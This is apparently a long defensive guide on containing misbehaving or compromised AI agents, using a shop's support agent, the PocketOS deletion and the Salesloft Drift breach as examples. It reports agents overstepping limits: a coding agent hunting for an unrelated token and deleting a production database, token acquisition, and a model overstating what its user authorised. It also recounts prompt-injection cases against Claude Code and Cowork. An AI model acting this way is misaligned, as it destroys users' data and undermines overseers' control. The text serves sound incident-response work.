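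Claude Code's auto mode may not suit a shop's support agent. It compares each action with what the user asked for, and a developer using Claude Code is usually trustworthy. The support agent's requests come from customers, any of whom may be an attacker. Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in a red-team exercise in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The shop would need an approver that checks the claims in each refund ticket against the shop's own policy and records.

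An approver can also judge an action by its effects instead of its wording. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that cleans up and rebuilds a software project. It deletes temporary files in one workspace and the source code in another, because each project's build file determines what "clean" means. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and gives a model a short report of the effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

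On a benchmark that hides the harm inside the tools a command invokes, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8 per cent of dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3 per cent with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked 1 per cent of matching harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so the result tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships. Caper also works only for effects that a snapshot can undo. A snapshot cannot reverse a refund or an email that has left the sandbox, so the shop would need the payment provider to offer a test mode.

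### The Guarded Incident Response Agent

*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a workshop paper, proposes the Guarded Incident Response Agent, a design for agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. The agent proposes a tool call, and a separate gate decides whether to authorise it. If the call is suspicious, the gate can block it, escalate it, or rewrite it as a dry run that reports what the call would do without carrying it out.

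For the support agent, the gate might block a request to export every transaction, turn a bulk refund into a dry run that lists the orders it would affect, and send a single large refund to a reviewer. The dry run is especially useful because it gives the reviewer evidence from the target system, and the agent can keep diagnosing the problem in the meantime.

The evaluation covered 2,250 simulated runs across five incidents and four kinds of prompt injection:

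| Measure | No gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which injected commands succeeded | 0.640 | 0.000 |
| Blast-radius score | 0.736 | 0.145 |
| Steps to mitigate the incident | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Injections hidden in tool outputs still had a success rate of 0.040 against a gate that checked only policy rules and argument format. The paper concludes that a gate must also check for injections.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the runs used a mock planner instead of a real language model. This isolates the effect of the gate but leaves out an agent that responds to a refusal by looking for another route. The slower mitigation is a real drawback for an agent repairing a live outage, since customers wait through the additional steps, though it would hardly matter for refunds.

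### When a thief has the credential

Human approval does not stop an outsider who uses a stolen credential directly, unless the target system requires approval itself. The outsider's requests bypass the approval gateway, so no reviewer sees them. The same can happen when an agent uses a password it has found.

The provider usually can't distinguish an agent's requests from those of any other client. This caused a problem for Anthropic with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. A malicious file contained an attacker's API key and instructions to upload the user's files with it. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's service, where Cowork's requests look like any other client's. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy on the agent's side that rejects any request without the session's own token. The proxy stops the agent from using someone else's key, but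 it can't stop a thief working from another machine, whose requests don't pass through it.

To stop the thief, the shop can ask the payment provider to hold every refund made with the stolen credential until someone releases it through a different login. The provider could instead require a one-time approval signed with a key that only the gateway holds. If the provider offers neither, the shop has to revoke the stolen credential before it resumes approving refunds. The reviewers' logins also need protection, because a thief who takes over one can approve the refunds himself.

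## Disabling some tools or scopes and keeping others

If reviewers miss most of the fake refunds, the shop can stop the agent from issuing any refunds. The agent can still search tickets, look up accounts and tell customers where their parcels are, while staff issue refunds by hand. This works when the shop knows which operation is causing the damage and can disable it without disabling the others. The shop has to prepare for this in advance with a sorted list of what the agent can do and credentials that it can restrict separately.

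### Sorting operations before an incident

Four questions are enough to sort the agent's operations into tiers: whether staff can undo the action, how sensitive the data is, how much one call can affect, and whether anything leaves the shop, such as money or a message. An operation belongs in the tier that fits its worst answer. Ticket search changes nothing, but tickets contain addresses and occasionally passwords, so it belongs in the same tier as account lookup.

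| Operation | Can staff undo it? | Data | Reach of one call | Effect outside the shop | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Not once data has leaked | Customers' messages | Many tickets | None by itself | Private |
| Account lookup | Not once data has leaked | Names, addresses, orders | One customer | None by itself | Private |
| Message sending | No | Whatever the agent includes | One customer | Yes | Outward |
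| Refunds | Sometimes, by asking for the money back | Payment details | One order | Yes | Outward |
| Permission changes | Yes, if someone notices | Potentially everything | Every tool | May let an outsider in | Control |

Each operation then gets a setting for each mode. "Standard replies" are fixed texts in which the agent fills in only an order number.

| Operation | Normal work and observation | Read-only | Human approval | Tools disabled after false refunds | Tools disabled after a suspected data leak | Full disable |
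|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Account lookup | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Message sending | Allow | Deny | Allow standard replies, require approval for others | Allow | Allow standard replies, deny others | Deny |
| Refunds | Allow | Deny | Require approval | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Permission changes | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

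The tier largely decides the setting in most columns, but the two columns for disabled tools depart from the tiers because they address one kind of harm. After a suspected leak, the software can still pass the agent the single ticket it is answering, so the agent can sort the ticket and send an acknowledgement.

The shop's agent has no tool for changing permissions, such as adding a staff login or creating a key. The row is still included because a credential may permit operations that no tool offers, including creating new credentials. According to a reply in the support thread *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*, the hosting platform Railway prevents apps with OAuth access from creating project tokens, because such a token would keep working after the user revoked the app.

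One tool can belong in two tiers. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing it means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Similarly, the shop's agent could use its message tool to say that a parcel is late or to promise a free replacement, so the table separates standard replies from other messages.

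Any tool that nobody has classified should be denied by default, because agents' tool lists change quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers added to public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

### Six ways to narrow access

Turning off a whole tool can be more than the incident requires. If the false refunds all went to three new customer accounts, the shop could refuse refunds to those accounts and keep issuing them to everyone else.

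| Cut by | Example for the shop | What the shop needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Turn off refunds | A gateway that every call passes through, or a separate credential for each tool |
| Scope | Let the payment credential look up transactions but not refund them | A provider that offers this scope and checks it |
| Customer account | Refuse refunds for three suspicious accounts | A target system that checks the customer on every request |
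| Data class | Show order status but hide addresses | Labelled data, and a credential that can exclude a label |
| Destination | Send messages only to the address on the customer's account | A mail service or gateway that checks recipients |
| Amount or rate | Refund at most $50 an order and $500 a day | A running total for each credential at the payment provider |

Disabling one tool while keeping others depends most on giving each its own credential. Suppose a shop's agent has a refund tool and a transaction lookup tool, and both share a payment key with the staff returns desk. The payment provider cannot tell the three apart, so blocking the agent's refunds also stops the returns desk. With three keys, the shop can disable the agent's refunds and keep the other two running.

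Some providers make it easy to disable some scopes and keep others. *Restricted API Keys is now in GA* (2025), from the messaging company Twilio, announced keys that customers can limit to particular products, such as messaging or number lookup. Narrow permissions are also useful to responders. Cloudflare (2026) added a permission to end user sessions without wider write access to an organisation's settings. A monitoring program could use a token with that permission to cut off a session automatically, and anyone who stole the token would not gain administrator access.

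Some services offer no way to narrow a credential's permissions. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) warns users of Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, that they cannot make its credential read-only or limit it to certain tables. A team using such a service would have to filter the agent's queries through its own program in front of the database, and keep the credential in that program.

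Cutting off access by data class works only if the data has already been labelled. Trend Micro (2026) reports that during the April 2026 breach at Vercel, another hosting platform, the intruders could read stored settings belonging to the teams whose access they had compromised, where customers had not marked those settings as sensitive. Labelling data after a theft begins does not protect what the thief has already copied.

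An amount limit needs to cap the total as well as each transaction. Twenty-five refunds of $40 each stay under a $50 ceiling but cost the shop $1,000. Surapani and colleagues include limits on combined actions among the main unsolved gaps in agent authorisation. Refunds are a simpler case, because a payment provider can keep a running total for each credential. A safe total is much harder to define for disclosures, where ten lookups might reveal nothing or might include the one customer a stalker wants to find.

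A credential can also work on systems outside its intended scope. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the October attacker at Railway stole a credential from a build server, a machine that turns customers' code into running programs. Railway meant the credential only for build work, but an internal task-scheduling system also accepted it. The attacker used that system to read records of other builds, including some of the variables passed to them. Railway revoked the credential about ten hours after the attacker had broken out of the build. The shop can look for such gaps in advance by testing each credential on the systems that should refuse it.

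It should also find out how to revoke each one. At Railway, deleting an API token takes effect immediately, but a person has to do it in the dashboard because the platform has no standard revocation endpoint for programs to call. OAuth access tokens there can keep working for up to an hour after a revocation.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the product. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

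The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could do anything else. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume holding the production database in nine seconds. The backups appeared to have been deleted too.

The next morning, people came to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it, then spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some new customers whose accounts were no longer in the database.

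Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on the Sunday. Its chief executive confirmed to Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). PocketOS therefore spent most of the outage waiting for someone who could start the recovery. Operators should find out whom to call at each provider before an incident occurs.

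Railway's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, explains that recovery was possible because the company keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was restored, apparently in full. Crane was wrong to think that every recent copy had gone, but he had good reason to, because Railway warned customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Its *Backups* page still carries the warning.

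When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* rightly cautions against treating this "confession" as understanding. A model generates such text from its training and the conversation, so the list is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

The search for a token was less surprising. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's report on the same model, which mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use. Anthropic found related behaviour in a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which sometimes worked around broken permission checks by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 in every million.

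Crane says that every Railway token was effectively an administrator's. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, says that narrower ones existed but concedes that the easiest route through the site produced one with access to the whole account. Both are partly right. Railway's *Public API* page lists tokens for an account, for one workspace, or for one environment within a project, so a token for the staging environment should not have reached production. But none of these types restricts the kind of operation, so a token created to manage production domains could presumably still delete the production volume. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* page lists access by role within chosen workspaces or projects, but no scope for domains alone.

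### Why sorting the agent's tools would have missed it

If PocketOS had denied the agent every tool listed as destructive but left it a command line, the agent could still have sent its request, because it used curl, an ordinary command-line program for web requests. A command line is a single entry on the tool list, but an agent can use it to carry out any operation that a reachable credential permits. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. PocketOS could have denied the command line too, but a coding agent is of little use if it cannot run commands.

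Limits at the provider would have applied to the token the agent found, because Railway received the delete request regardless of which tool sent it. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been scoped only to domains. A rate limit would not have stopped the deletion, because it took a single API request and Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 an hour.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or getting approval by text message or email. An agent can easily type a name, so approval by text message is much better, as long as the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

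Railway also recommends its MCP server, which leaves no token on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Using it would have removed the cause in this case. But the server's fixed set of tools restricts only requests that go through the server, and an agent that finds an older token in a file can still use it to bypass the server. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

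### Delayed deletion

Railway's main remedy was to delay deletions made through its API. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but API deletions took effect at once. The company knew of this gap. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API and losing production data, with no mention of an agent. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS deletion, announced that API deletions now also wait 48 hours.

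Railway now accepts the delete request, queues the volume for removal and emails the owner a link to restore it. An agent that holds only an API token cannot read that email. The delay offers the same protection whether the request came from a confused agent, a thief or a tired employee, so the owner can cancel the deletion without first working out who requested it.

The delay can cause problems, though the two described here are minor compared with losing a database. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept repeating a deletion because the reply indicated success while the volume was still there. An agent could misread the result in the same way and try something more drastic, so the reply should include a notice about the wait. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted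 towards the storage limit.

A more serious weakness is that someone has to notice the deletion in time. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but an archive that nobody opens at weekends could have been gone by Monday. The delay also applies only to deleting volumes. An agent with a database login could still empty the tables inside a volume, and a thief could still copy the data.

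Delaying an operation can move it into a safer tier. If the payment provider held each of the agent's refunds for a day before sending the money, the shop could cancel the false ones, so it could leave refunds on in more kinds of incident. The delay would also make honest customers wait an extra day for their money.

### Tools that are harmless apart

Sorting tools one at a time also misses risks that arise when an agent uses them together. If the shop's agent can both look up accounts and send messages, it can send one customer's address to another, though neither tool alone allows this. OpenAI therefore recommends testing tools in combination as well as individually.

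A set of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five tools and 780 for forty, and chains of three add more. It is more practical to check whether one session contains all three of the capabilities that Willison identified as sufficient for data theft. This requires labeling each tool with whichever of the three it has.

| Tool | Reads private data | Brings in untrusted text | Can send data out |
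|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account lookup | Yes | Possibly, in fields that customers fill in | No |
| Message sending | No | No | Yes |
| Refunds | No | No | Only if the refund carries a note |

Ticket search supplies two of the three, and adding the message tool supplies the third. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about an email inbox, which an agent needs permission to read and which also delivers an attacker's instructions.

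Removing any one capability breaks the combination, but the agent cannot answer anyone if the shop turns off messages, and it cannot find the order if the shop turns off both kinds of private reading. Removing the untrusted text is often the least disruptive option, even though the agent's whole job seems to be reading tickets. The shop can replace the free-text box with a form that asks for an order number and one of five reasons, such as a lost parcel or a damaged item. The agent receives only those two fields and keeps lookups, refunds and messages. Anything else the customer wants to say goes to staff.

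This also stops false refunds caused by planted instructions, which turning off messages would not do. A customer can still lie about a parcel, but that is ordinary fraud, and the courier's records help catch it. The shop has to start new sessions without the old memory and check other places where customers can write freely, such as delivery notes.

Some customers' problems will not fit a form. For those, the shop can tie each session to the customer who opened the ticket, so that the agent can look up only that person's account and message only that person. Someone who hides malicious instructions in a ticket could then obtain only their own data. The database and the mail service have to enforce these limits, and the customer has to be logged in, since anyone can type someone else's email address into a ticket.

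### When a narrow cut misses something

Disabling only some access depends on the organization having identified everything the attacker can use. In May 2026, Grafana Labs, a software company, detected an attack through a compromised software package. It quickly rotated many tokens but missed one, which the attackers used to get into its code repositories. A later review found that the attackers had compromised an automated workflow that the company had first judged unaffected.

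Grafana Labs was restricting tokens rather than an agent's tools, but the shop could make the same mistake. If it turns off refunds and then finds a login it doesn't recognise in the customer database, it has misjudged the incident and can no longer assume that the tools it left on are uncompromised. It should immediately cut off more of the agent's access, and restore it only after checking each credential. Responders to the Salesloft Drift incident eventually had to widen their restrictions in the same way.

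## Full disable and the return to service

If the shop can't quickly find out which of the agent's tools an intruder could use, it should move to full disable, which stops the agent and revokes all its credentials. This leaves the shop without the agent's work, and some harm continues because a password inside stolen data keeps working until its owner changes it.

### The order of a shutdown

The shop should take six steps, in this order:

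1. Copy the evidence.
2. Block new credentials.
3. Revoke every existing credential.
4. Stop running and scheduled work.
5. Test that the old access has ended.
6. Move customers to a fallback.

CoSAI also puts forensic copying before containment, but if refunds are still going out, the shop can block them at the payment provider before making the copies.

The shop blocks new credentials before revoking old ones because the agent's software requests another token as soon as one fails. If the shop revokes first, the agent may regain access within a second. Blocking new tokens can take several steps. In Okta for AI Agents, a product for managing agents' identities, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. Okta calls this a kill switch, but nothing triggers it automatically, and tokens the agent already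 has remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Disabling the authorization server also cuts off any other agent that uses it, which is a good reason to give an important agent its own server.

The third step needs a complete list of credentials. For the support agent, this includes the refresh tokens for the helpdesk and the payment provider, the database login, the key for the model provider and any credentials the sub-agents hold. After an intrusion, the list also has to include any keys or accounts the intruder may have added.

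Revoking credentials leaves the agent's software running, possibly with a database connection it opened earlier. AWS's *Stop a running session* describes a command that immediately ends one agent session and any reply it is still streaming. The caller has to supply the session's ID, so AWS recommends keeping a list of active sessions. Ending a session doesn't switch off the timer that starts new ones. If the shop has a nightly job that reopens unanswered tickets, that job will start the agent again. The agent will fail without credentials, but failed jobs can pile up in a queue and all run at once when the shop restores access.

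For the fifth step, staff send a harmless read request with each old credential, from a machine outside the agent's environment, and check that the target system refuses it. Under the usual web conventions, a 401 error means the system doesn't accept the credential, while a 403 error often means it recognises the caller but forbids that request, so a credential that produces a 403 may still work for something else. Staff should repeat the test once the longest-lived token should have expired, and check the target systems' logs for successful requests made with the old credentials.

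When the agent is fully disabled, people usually take over its work. With the agent's drafts, one employee could check and release 120 refunds in a day, at four minutes each. Without them, the employee also has to find the order and write the reply. If that doubles the time to eight minutes, 200 refunds take almost 27 hours, so the shop needs four employees instead of two. A simple program that shows the delivery status for an order number would do some of this work, because it needs no model. It should have its own credential, since reusing the agent's would undo the shutdown.

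### Half-finished refunds

To issue a refund, the agent's software sends the payment request, marks the order as refunded in the database, and messages the customer. If the shop stops the agent between the payment and the database update, the customer has the money but the database still shows an open claim. An employee who works through the backlog may then pay the claim again.

A soft stop avoids this by refusing new work and letting running tasks finish, whereas a hard stop cuts everything off at once. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, advises customers to define both in advance for every critical agent. For the support agent, a soft stop might let a session that has already paid a refund complete the other two writes, and end every other session immediately. The agent would then keep its database and messaging access for perhaps another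 minute, which is acceptable if it is only issuing refunds for the wrong amount but a bad idea if it is following a planted instruction to send out customer records.

After a hard stop, staff have to find the interrupted refunds themselves. The agent's software can make this easier by writing a log entry before and after each step. If 12 sessions were running and three have a "payment started" entry without a "payment finished" entry, staff look up those three at the payment provider by refund number. They also complete any database record or message that has no "finished" entry.

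Other systems may depend on the agent too. If the warehouse program puts returned goods back on sale when the agent marks an order refunded, the stock figures will be wrong while the agent is off. Staff who issue refunds by hand have to update the same record, or someone will have to correct the stock figures afterwards.

### Stopping a request, a session, an agent or an account

The shop may be able to stop only part of the agent's work. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

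| What the operator stops | When it fits the shop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The agent proposes one refund for the wrong amount | The same session can propose another |
| One session | One ticket contains a planted instruction | Other sessions, which may read the same text |
| One agent | The cause is unknown, or is in the agent's memory | Other agents, and anyone with a copied credential |
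| The whole account | Several agents are misbehaving, or an intruder has an administrator's login | Anyone using a copied credential at an outside system |

MuleSoft makes a reasonable case for the smaller stops. It argues that on most platforms an operator can stop an agent only by tearing down the environment it runs in, and that operators hesitate because this also shuts down healthy agents.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes how to stop a single agent. Requests to the model pass through a gateway called a model proxy. One policy on the proxy flags suspicious behaviour, and a person reviews the flags. If that person chooses quarantine, a second policy refuses every request that carries the agent's identity, so the agent's software gets no new tool calls from the model.

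According to MuleSoft's instructions, the operator has to apply the two quarantine policies to each proxy separately and configure both policies to identify agents in the same way. The feature works only on gateways that the customer manages. These limits make it narrower than MuleSoft promises in its marketing, which says that no proxy in the system will route a quarantined agent's traffic. An agent that found a key for another model provider might also get around the proxy, unless the network blocks that route.

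The bigger problem in a credential incident is that cutting off the model doesn't cancel the payment credential. Axios writes that the product blocks any credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft describes a related system that fetches credentials only when an agent needs them, keeps them in temporary memory and wipes them when someone revokes access. Wiping removes the agent's copy of a credential, but not a copy that a thief has made.

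"Kill switch" now refers to quite different controls. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* uses the term for a feature that counts how many times the same record triggers the same agent in a day.

| Product | What it cuts off | Who or what triggers it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft | The agent's access to models through protected proxies | A person, after reviewing flags | Credentials at other systems |
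| Okta | New tokens | An administrator, in three places | Existing tokens, until expiry or revocation |
| ServiceNow | The agent | A daily threshold for repeated runs | Misuse that doesn't repeat on one record |

An operator who buys one of these still has to do most of the six steps by hand. MuleSoft sensibly recommends rehearsing a stop and a restore on an agent that isn't in production.

People also have to decide in time. OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitor flags a dangerous agent, responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing by default is a good idea because the activity stops even if the team can't decide. But 30 minutes is far too long for payments, since a thief taking one $40 refund a second could take $72,000 in that time.

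### The Salesloft Drift incident

Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then reached Drift's environment on AWS and took the customers' tokens without needing to trick the chat agent.

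From 8 to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the main aim was to find more credentials. After each export, the intruder searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked administrators to log in again to restore the connection, and told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident didn't affect them.

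That was wrong. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft* (Martin, 2025) reports that Salesforce also disabled Drift on 28 August, and then every other Salesloft integration. Salesloft announced on 2 September that it would take Drift offline, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline to Build Security Following Hack Targeting Salesforce Customers*. It did so at 6 a.m. Eastern time on 5 September.

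| Step | What it closed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August: revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens | Salesforce data, through those tokens | Email tokens, API keys that customers managed, the route into Drift, secrets in the stolen data |
| 28 August: Google and Salesforce disable integrations | Workspace email, and Salesforce through any Salesloft product | API keys that customers managed, the route into Drift, secrets in the stolen data |
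| 5 September: take Drift offline | Drift itself | API keys that customers had not revoked, secrets in the stolen data |

The first containment closed the Salesforce route but probably saved little data, since it came two days after the last theft that Larsen and colleagues date. Its main fault was the assumption that someone who had reached Drift's store of tokens had taken only one kind. At the software company Elastic, for example, the incident left Salesforce data untouched but exposed one email account through Drift Email.

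Asking customers to reconnect on 20 August was also premature. Responders did not yet know how the intruder had got in, so customers who reconnected were putting fresh tokens into a system that nobody had cleaned. Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found suspicious activity that continued until 5 September. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that the intruder created at least one new user account in early September, after the revocation. Little came of that account, but it could have given the intruder a way back in.

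Central revocation didn't cover everything either. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens by rotating the client keys it managed, but customers who had connected Drift to other products with an API key had to revoke that key themselves, inside each product. Secrets in the stolen data also had to be dealt with separately. Cloudflare searched its own stolen support cases, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all.

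Cloudflare's response also shows that a customer can act without waiting for the vendor. The Record reports that Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after the revocation. By 25 August it had decided to go further than the vendor recommended. According to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025), it disabled its Drift user account, revoked the client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from its systems.

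The wider shutdown seriously disrupted customers' work. Drift was offline for 11 days, which left customers without the chat agent on their websites, Drift Email and a feature called Fastlane. Salesloft's main sales product stayed up but was cut off from Salesforce for around ten days. Sales staff could still make calls, send emails and book meetings, but none of this activity reached Salesforce. Imports from Salesforce stopped, automatic rules that depended on its data didn't run, and forecasts were stale or unavailable. Salesloft's other AI agents kept running on the data they had last copied. Before each customer could reconnect, Salesloft had to help reconcile the two sets of records, which had been changing separately during the outage.

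Mandiant later found no sign of a compromise in Salesloft's main product beyond limited reconnaissance, so Salesforce had cut off a product that was probably safe. Cutting it off on 28 August was still the right decision, because the first estimate of the scope had just proved wrong and nobody had yet verified that Drift and the main product were separate. In March 2026 Salesloft's parent announced that it would gradually retire Drift. Salesloft presents this as a change of strategy in favour of a partner's product, and there is no good basis for attributing it to the shutdown.

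### Why leaked keys stay valid

Salesloft revoked its tokens within two weeks of the first theft, which is fast by ordinary standards. GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for leaked secrets and, where it can, tests them automatically. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that more than 64 per cent of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Nearly 70 per cent had still worked in January 2025, so fewer than one in ten of those stopped working over the following year. The share was higher among secrets found more recently, at 77 per cent for those from 2025.

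GitGuardian has a commercial interest in a large number, but the result is hard to dismiss because a retest simply checks whether a secret works. The meaning of the number is less certain, because it covers only secrets that GitGuardian can test, and the company estimates that about 10 per cent of valid secrets, such as keys to test systems, carry little risk.

GitGuardian attributes the delay to teams' fear of breaking something. They have copied the same key into build systems, software images and shared settings, sometimes at other companies, and can't tell what depends on it. This is plausible, but a retest can't show why an owner left a key active. Some owners may never have noticed the leak or may have ignored the warning. When GitGuardian and Google emailed 600 organisations about leaked private keys, fewer than 10 per cent replied.

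In *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026), the company recommends issuing a replacement key, moving every program to it, watching for faults, and only then revoking the old key and confirming that it no longer works. That is good advice for an old leak that nobody seems to be using, but it is dangerous during an active theft. At the $70 a minute that Google observed in one theft of model access, two hours spent moving programs to a new key would cost $8,400. If the breakage would cost less than the theft, the shop should revoke the payment credential immediately and repair whatever breaks.

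It can make that decision much easier by finding out in advance which programs depend on the credential. The payment provider's log shows which programs have used it, although one month of the log could miss a job that runs every quarter. If each program had its own credential, this search would be unnecessary.

### Conditions for restoring access

Returning an agent to service after a false alarm can be simple. MuleSoft advertises a restore button that returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, so undoing a mistaken quarantine takes only seconds. After a real prompt injection, however, that state may include the planted instruction.

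Before the shop gives back any access it removed, in whichever containment mode, it should be able to answer yes to five questions:

- Has it found the cause and removed it?
- Does the agent have new credentials, with no more scope than its work needs?
- Has someone checked the agent's memory and queued work?
- Has the agent passed tests that include the original attack?
- Has a named person approved this particular step?

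For the shop, a narrower credential means one that can issue refunds and nothing else, unlike the original payment key.

Memory is the hardest to check. An agent may read a false refund policy in a ticket, store a summary of it, and later turn the summary into a rule that a sub-agent also follows. Deleting the ticket leaves the summary and the rule, which may contain none of the original words. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed several hundred papers on agents that store and reuse what they learn. They point out that a single success proves an attack works, while a recovery has to hold everywhere the agent might reuse the stored material. They found little research on repairing material derived from a bad entry, or on how agents behave after they resume learning. Because there is so little evidence that cleaning works, the shop should restore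 memory from a copy made before the first poisoned ticket, or start with an empty memory. It would lose some useful notes about customers, but the agent can look up most of that information again.

Queued work includes the agent's drafts, scheduled jobs, and half-finished refunds. The shop should clear the old jobs before it turns the timer back on.

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before an AI system returns to production. A single failed attempt proves very little, since the model's responses vary. If the planted instruction still works one time in ten, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is 0.9^*n*, which is about 35 per cent for ten runs and just under 5 per cent for 29. Testers should use a copy of the agent with simulated tools. They should also try reworded versions of the attack, since repeating the original can only show that the original wording is blocked.

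Access can then come back in stages. The periods below are only an example, and a busier shop could learn enough in less time.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the approver needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handle copies of old tickets with simulated tools | Clean results on the original attack and variations |
| 2 | Read real tickets and draft replies and refunds | One day of drafts that staff would have written themselves |
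| 3 | Issue refunds after a person approves each one | Three days with no unexplained request, and reviewers who catch the fake ones |
| 4 | Issue refunds up to $50 each and $500 a day alone | A week in which every refund matches a tool call and a genuine order |
| 5 | Work normally with the narrower credential | Continued monitoring |

If anything fails, the agent goes back at least one stage, and the shop investigates the cause again. The $500 daily limit restricts the loss from a mistake while the shop tests the agent, but a week without failures at that limit doesn't prove that the agent is safe with larger sums.

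Salesloft's recovery followed a similar order. Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* describes how Salesloft's main product reconnected to Salesforce while Drift stayed excluded. By 7 September, Dynatrace had told customers in *Salesloft Drift Incident* that the connections were back. Drift returned on 16 September with its chat and reporting features, and other companies' integrations followed gradually. In the meantime, Salesloft had rotated customer and internal credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges. Mandiant did not finish its work until 30 September, two weeks after the relaunch. Relaunching before then was a risk, but a smaller one than the reconnection in August, because Mandiant had already traced the route into Drift and judged the incident contained.

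### Who may lift a restriction

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) sets out Google's plan for checking each action that people and agents take on company data. It distinguishes challenges from containments. A challenge requires more information before the system grants access. The person might have to explain a request, touch a physical security key or get a manager's approval, and can carry on after passing. A containment removes some or all of the person's or agent's access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but others stay until the security team lifts them, perhaps after interviewing the person and their manager.

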